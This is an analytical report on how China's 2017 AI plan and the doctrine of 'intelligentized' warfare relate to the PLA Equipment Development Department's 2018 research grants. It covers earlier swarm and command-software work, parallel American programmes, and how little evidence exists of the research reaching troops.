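Chinese military researchers were working on most of the 2018 guide's subjects before the 2017 AI plan or Xi Jinping's call for military "intelligentization" appeared, so the two policies probably explain less about the choice of topics than their timing suggests. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan thirteen months before the guide, and Xi made his call in a report to a Party congress ten months before it.

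### What intelligentized warfare means

PLA writers usually describe modernisation as three overlapping stages. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, sets them out as follows. Mechanization gives the force modern weapons in sufficient numbers. Informatization connects these weapons and turns their activity into data. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

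In air defence, for example, mechanization supplies the missile launcher, and informatization lets its crew see an aircraft that a distant ship has detected. Intelligentization adds software that merges reports from many sensors, picks the best launcher and proposes the shot. The aim is to speed up the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

Some PLA writers go further and predict a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought, according to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Commanders would then be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", supervising the machines and keeping final authority without taking part in each decision.

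Kania doubted that the PLA would soon adopt full autonomy. Its senior officers like to make decisions themselves and often distrust their subordinates. That could make them reluctant to delegate to software, or it could lead them to prefer software to junior officers.

She also found no formal PLA strategy for AI in 2017 and no agreed theory of its use in war. When the EDD prepared its 2018 guide, there was therefore little that could be called doctrine, only speeches, articles and textbook passages that were not always consistent.

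### How the idea became official

A board game did much to spread the idea. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. PLA strategists saw in the match a machine doing something close to a commander's work, and the journal *China Military Science* soon published a summary of a workshop on what it meant for military command. The official texts came more slowly:

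| Year | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Defence white paper | Lists "smart" and unmanned weapons among world trends |
| 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress | A call to speed up military intelligentization |
| 2019 | Defence white paper | "Intelligent warfare is on the horizon" |
| 2020 | Party proposals for the 2021–2025 five-year plan | Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization are to advance together |
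| 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress | A call for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" |
| 2025 | Party proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) | Unmanned intelligent forces, and the means to counter them |

The wording became more specific over the decade, from describing a worldwide trend to describing a type of force that the PLA should build, but even the later texts are very general. The passages above name no system and set no budget for AI research, so an official could cite them to support a drone swarm, a smarter missile or a warehouse database.

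### What the 2017 plan says about the military

The New Generation AI Development Plan is mainly an economic programme. It aims to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan.

The 2017 AI plan's military provisions are short. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction" (军事推演), which covers wargaming, simulation and analysis of operations. Under the heading of military-civil fusion, it called for regular coordination between universities, companies, research institutes and the defence industry. It also wanted civilian and military users to share results with each other, and civilian teams to join defence AI projects.

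The Ministry of Science and Technology leads implementation of the 2017 AI plan. Kania lists the EDD among the other bodies officially responsible for carrying it out, alongside the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and the office of the Party's commission for military-civil fusion. This responsibility is the most direct formal connection between the plan and the EDD, but it does not show that the plan came with money for the department's grants.

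### The plan's main project money is civilian

The ministry's funding calls show where much of the plan's money goes. Its guide for 2021, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*, states in its first line that the programme implements the 2017 plan. The guide offers 534 million yuan (about $83 million) in central government funding for 21 tasks. That is about fourteen times the maximum combined funding for the 22 AI and unmanned topics in the EDD's 2018 guide, although the two guides cover different years and types of work.

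None of the 21 tasks names a military user. One calls for a system that diagnoses diseases in pigs and poultry and covers at least 400 million chickens. Others include simulated child patients for training rural doctors, software for designing chips, and early warning of epidemics. For most tasks outside basic theory, applicants must find at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the state, which suits companies with a product to sell.

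Some of the technology could still be useful to the PLA. One task is to build a platform that trains at least 1,000 software agents to cooperate or compete through reinforcement learning, which the EDD also wanted for planning battles. The ministry asks for tests in traffic control, power grids and logistics, but similar methods could coordinate drones. Another task is to build a general-purpose controller that lets autonomous machines avoid obstacles and follow a leader.

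Teams working on the three basic-theory tasks must also release their data, models and code. A military laboratory could use these without receiving any of the ministry's money. The civilian programme may therefore help military research more through its results than its budget, and a count of EDD grants would not include that help.

### The case for a link

The plan has five research directions: big-data intelligence, cross-media intelligence (which combines text, images, sound and other data), swarm intelligence, hybrid intelligence that joins people and machines, and autonomous systems. The last three closely match the EDD's 2018 topics.

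The match extends to military uses. The State Council named command decisions first among them, and a year later the EDD was offering grants for software to draft and revise a commander's plans. SASTIND's call that same summer also included human-machine control and autonomous systems. The two funders have different jobs but chose similar subjects soon after the national plan, so a common instruction is a reasonable explanation.

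The EDD's procedures make such an instruction easy to carry out. If the leadership wanted more work on swarms, officials could add swarm topics to the next guide.

Relying on events after July 2017 weakens this case. If the military was already funding the same subjects, the plan cannot have introduced them.

### What the PLA was funding before the plan

The best test would be an EDD topic list from 2016 or early 2017. One may well have existed, but none is readily available to the public. The EDD's review rules, issued three months before the plan, show that the grant system was in place by then, but not what it was funding.

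Indirect evidence suggests that the funding started earlier. In November 2017 Kania reported that the PLA was already funding military AI under the 2016–2020 five-year plan, through the EDD and the services' equipment departments. The research included data links for drone swarms, target recognition, human-machine "fusion" and decision aids for fighter pilots, all of which are close to topics in the 2018 guide.

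Her report came out only four months after the AI plan, which left little time to write a call, review bids and start work. But she offered the sources for several of these projects only on request, so readers cannot check when each one began.

Other work has firmer dates:

- **Swarms.** CETC flew 67 drones together in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017, a month before the plan.
- **Ground vehicles.** In autumn 2016 the Army's equipment department held a contest in which unmanned vehicles carried out tasks such as reconnaissance.
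- **Boats.** Shanghai University began developing its Jinghai unmanned boat in 2010, and the EDD's predecessor later evaluated it.
- **Command software.** A team at the National University of Defense Technology began work in 2006 on making the PLA's command systems more automated.
- **Missiles.** An article on "missile intelligentization" appeared in a Chinese weapons journal in 2004.

In July 2016 the National Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder, published *关于发布共融机器人基础理论与关键技术研究重大研究计划2016年度项目指南的通告*, a call for research on robots that work with people and with one another. The call covered swarm intelligence and ways for machines to understand human intentions, and it listed national defence as one of the needs behind the research. It thus included two of the 2017 AI plan's main directions a year before the plan came out.

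University researchers also worked on drone swarms. At Beihang University, which has close ties to military aviation, Qiu and Duan studied how the rules that birds follow in a flock could keep drones in formation. Their paper, *从鸟群群集飞行到无人机自主集群编队* (2017), appeared in the third issue of that year's volume, apparently before the AI plan.

These cases make it unlikely that the plan created the PLA's interest in swarms, autonomous vehicles or automated command. They do not show how much the EDD was spending on each subject before the plan, so it could still have led to a large increase in spending.

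### American programmes as a common source

Some of the shared interests probably came from the United States. In the mid-2010s the Pentagon tried to preserve its military lead through AI, robotics and closer teamwork between people and machines, an effort it called the Third Offset. Kania found that PLA researchers followed this effort closely and adopted some of its concepts, including the distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop".

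They also studied Deep Green, a 2000s project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its software was meant to generate possible courses of action for a commander, compare them and predict their results. The EDD's battle-planning topic has much the same purpose but uses deep reinforcement learning, a newer method that AlphaGo had made famous.

Drone research shows a similar parallel. *Development status and key technologies of cooperative control of bird-inspired UAV swarms* (He, Chen et al., 2024) lists several US swarm projects that began in 2014 or 2015. One of them, Gremlins, aimed to launch drones from an aircraft in flight and recover them afterwards. One of the EDD's 2018 topics had the same aim.

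The resemblance suggests copying but does not prove it. The review by He and colleagues came out six years after the guide, and engineers who want reusable swarms may reach the same idea independently. Still, an American project from 2015 is at least as plausible a source for this topic as a Chinese plan that mentions swarms only in general terms.

### What PLA authors say they need

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles on AI from January 2024 to July 2025, taken from 16 academic journals and newspapers with PLA links. They also examined officers' public statements and media reports. They found that the main concern was the kill chain. The academic articles argued for using AI to connect the chain's stages, combine information from land, sea, air and other domains, coordinate groups of machines, and move and process data faster.

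Ordinary readers in the force saw the same interest in *PLA Daily*, the military's main newspaper, which carried one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains. The writers came from academies, combat brigades and a provincial command. Official media also promoted AI for logistics tasks such as managing warehouses and getting supplies to the front.

PLA authors acknowledge that the force lacks data and good enough algorithms, and that many commanders do not understand AI well. They also worry about hidden backdoors, enemy AI and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees too narrow a range of information and makes worse decisions.

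PLA researchers were already complaining about a shortage of data when Kania wrote in 2017. The shortage is hard to solve with grants alone because the PLA has little recent combat experience to collect data from and cannot easily obtain good data on how an opponent would fight.

Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, uncontrolled AI or political instability in the journal articles they reviewed. The EDD's 2018 guide has a similar gap on human control. These gaps may reflect real priorities, or officers may discuss such matters only in classified papers. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent what the PLA does.

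The EDD offered grants in 2018 for research on coordinating machines and moving data under attack, and PLA authors still treated both as unfinished work in 2025. These articles show that the demand has lasted, but they cannot explain the 2018 grants.

### Does doctrine drive the money or label it?

On one view, the funding follows from doctrine. The leadership decides what kind of war to prepare for, the EDD turns that decision into research topics, and researchers compete to supply the technology. The EDD's central role in equipment planning and its formal responsibility under the AI plan support this view. So does the low weight that reviewers give to military use, which leaves officials to judge it.

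On the other view, "intelligentized" is a new name for work engineers were already doing. A laboratory that has studied formation flight for years can call it swarm intelligence once that phrase attracts funding. Kania suggested that the services might similarly use intelligentization to argue for their share when competing for resources.

The 2018 guide's budget fits the second view slightly better, because the two AI and unmanned series made up only a small part of it. A department that had reorganised its research around intelligentized warfare would probably have spent more on them, although software research is cheap and the budget for classified topics may have been split differently.

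Researchers may also have influenced the policy. Liu Guozhi, then head of the Science and Technology Commission, publicly predicted in March 2017 that AI would bring a profound military revolution. Four months later, his commission had a role in the national AI plan. Li Deyi, a major general who had been deputy director of an EDD research institute, also chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Nothing public shows that either man wrote the plan's military provisions, but people in their positions could both advise on policy and shape research.

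The plan and the Party's language most likely gave existing work higher priority and brought more civilian researchers into it. They probably did not determine most of the individual topics. A pre-2017 EDD guide with no swarm or human-machine topics would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### Has the research reached the troops?

Pre-research is meant to stop before a weapon exists, so most of its direct products are modest. The 2025 call from the national key laboratory for swarm coordination illustrates them, although the call does not mention the EDD. A team working on radio frequencies for unmanned systems must deliver three reports, two papers and code that runs in a simulation. Another must build a prototype for sharing data securely between unmanned ground systems.

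Patents are also weak evidence of use, because a patented method may never reach a unit. The EDD's 61st Research Institute, for example, obtained patents related to cognitive radio, which senses how crowded the airwaves are and adapts, but the patents alone don't show that any unit received it.

Demonstrations show more, but publicity can exaggerate them. CETC did fly its swarms, but media reports were accompanied by computer-generated footage of a swarm finding and destroying a missile launcher. In 2017 Kania also saw an exhibit at Beijing's Military Museum that depicted a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, which is evidence of an ambition rather than a capability.

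Displaying equipment in a parade falls somewhere between demonstrating it and deploying it. The PLA displayed the HSU001, an unmanned submersible developed by Harbin Engineering University, in 2019, and a wider range of unmanned aircraft, vehicles and submersibles in September 2025. Officials said the equipment in the 2025 parade was in active service, but observers can learn little from a parade about how many of each system the PLA has or how well the software works.

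A few systems have reached PLA units. Kania reported that the PLA Navy used the ASN-216, a drone that can take off, land and film by itself. By December 2015, the team at the National University of Defense Technology had supplied a new command system to some units, at least for trials. Chinese media praised it as an "external brain" for commanders but published too little detail to show how much AI it contained.

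Both cases show that Chinese research on automation can reach military users, but neither is evidence that the EDD's later AI grants have done so. Military units had the command system before the EDD existed, and no public source connects the drone to the department's pre-research funds. The public record contains no clear case of an EDD grant for AI leading to a fielded weapon. Such cases may exist, since a successful project could move into a classified development programme and stop producing public documents.
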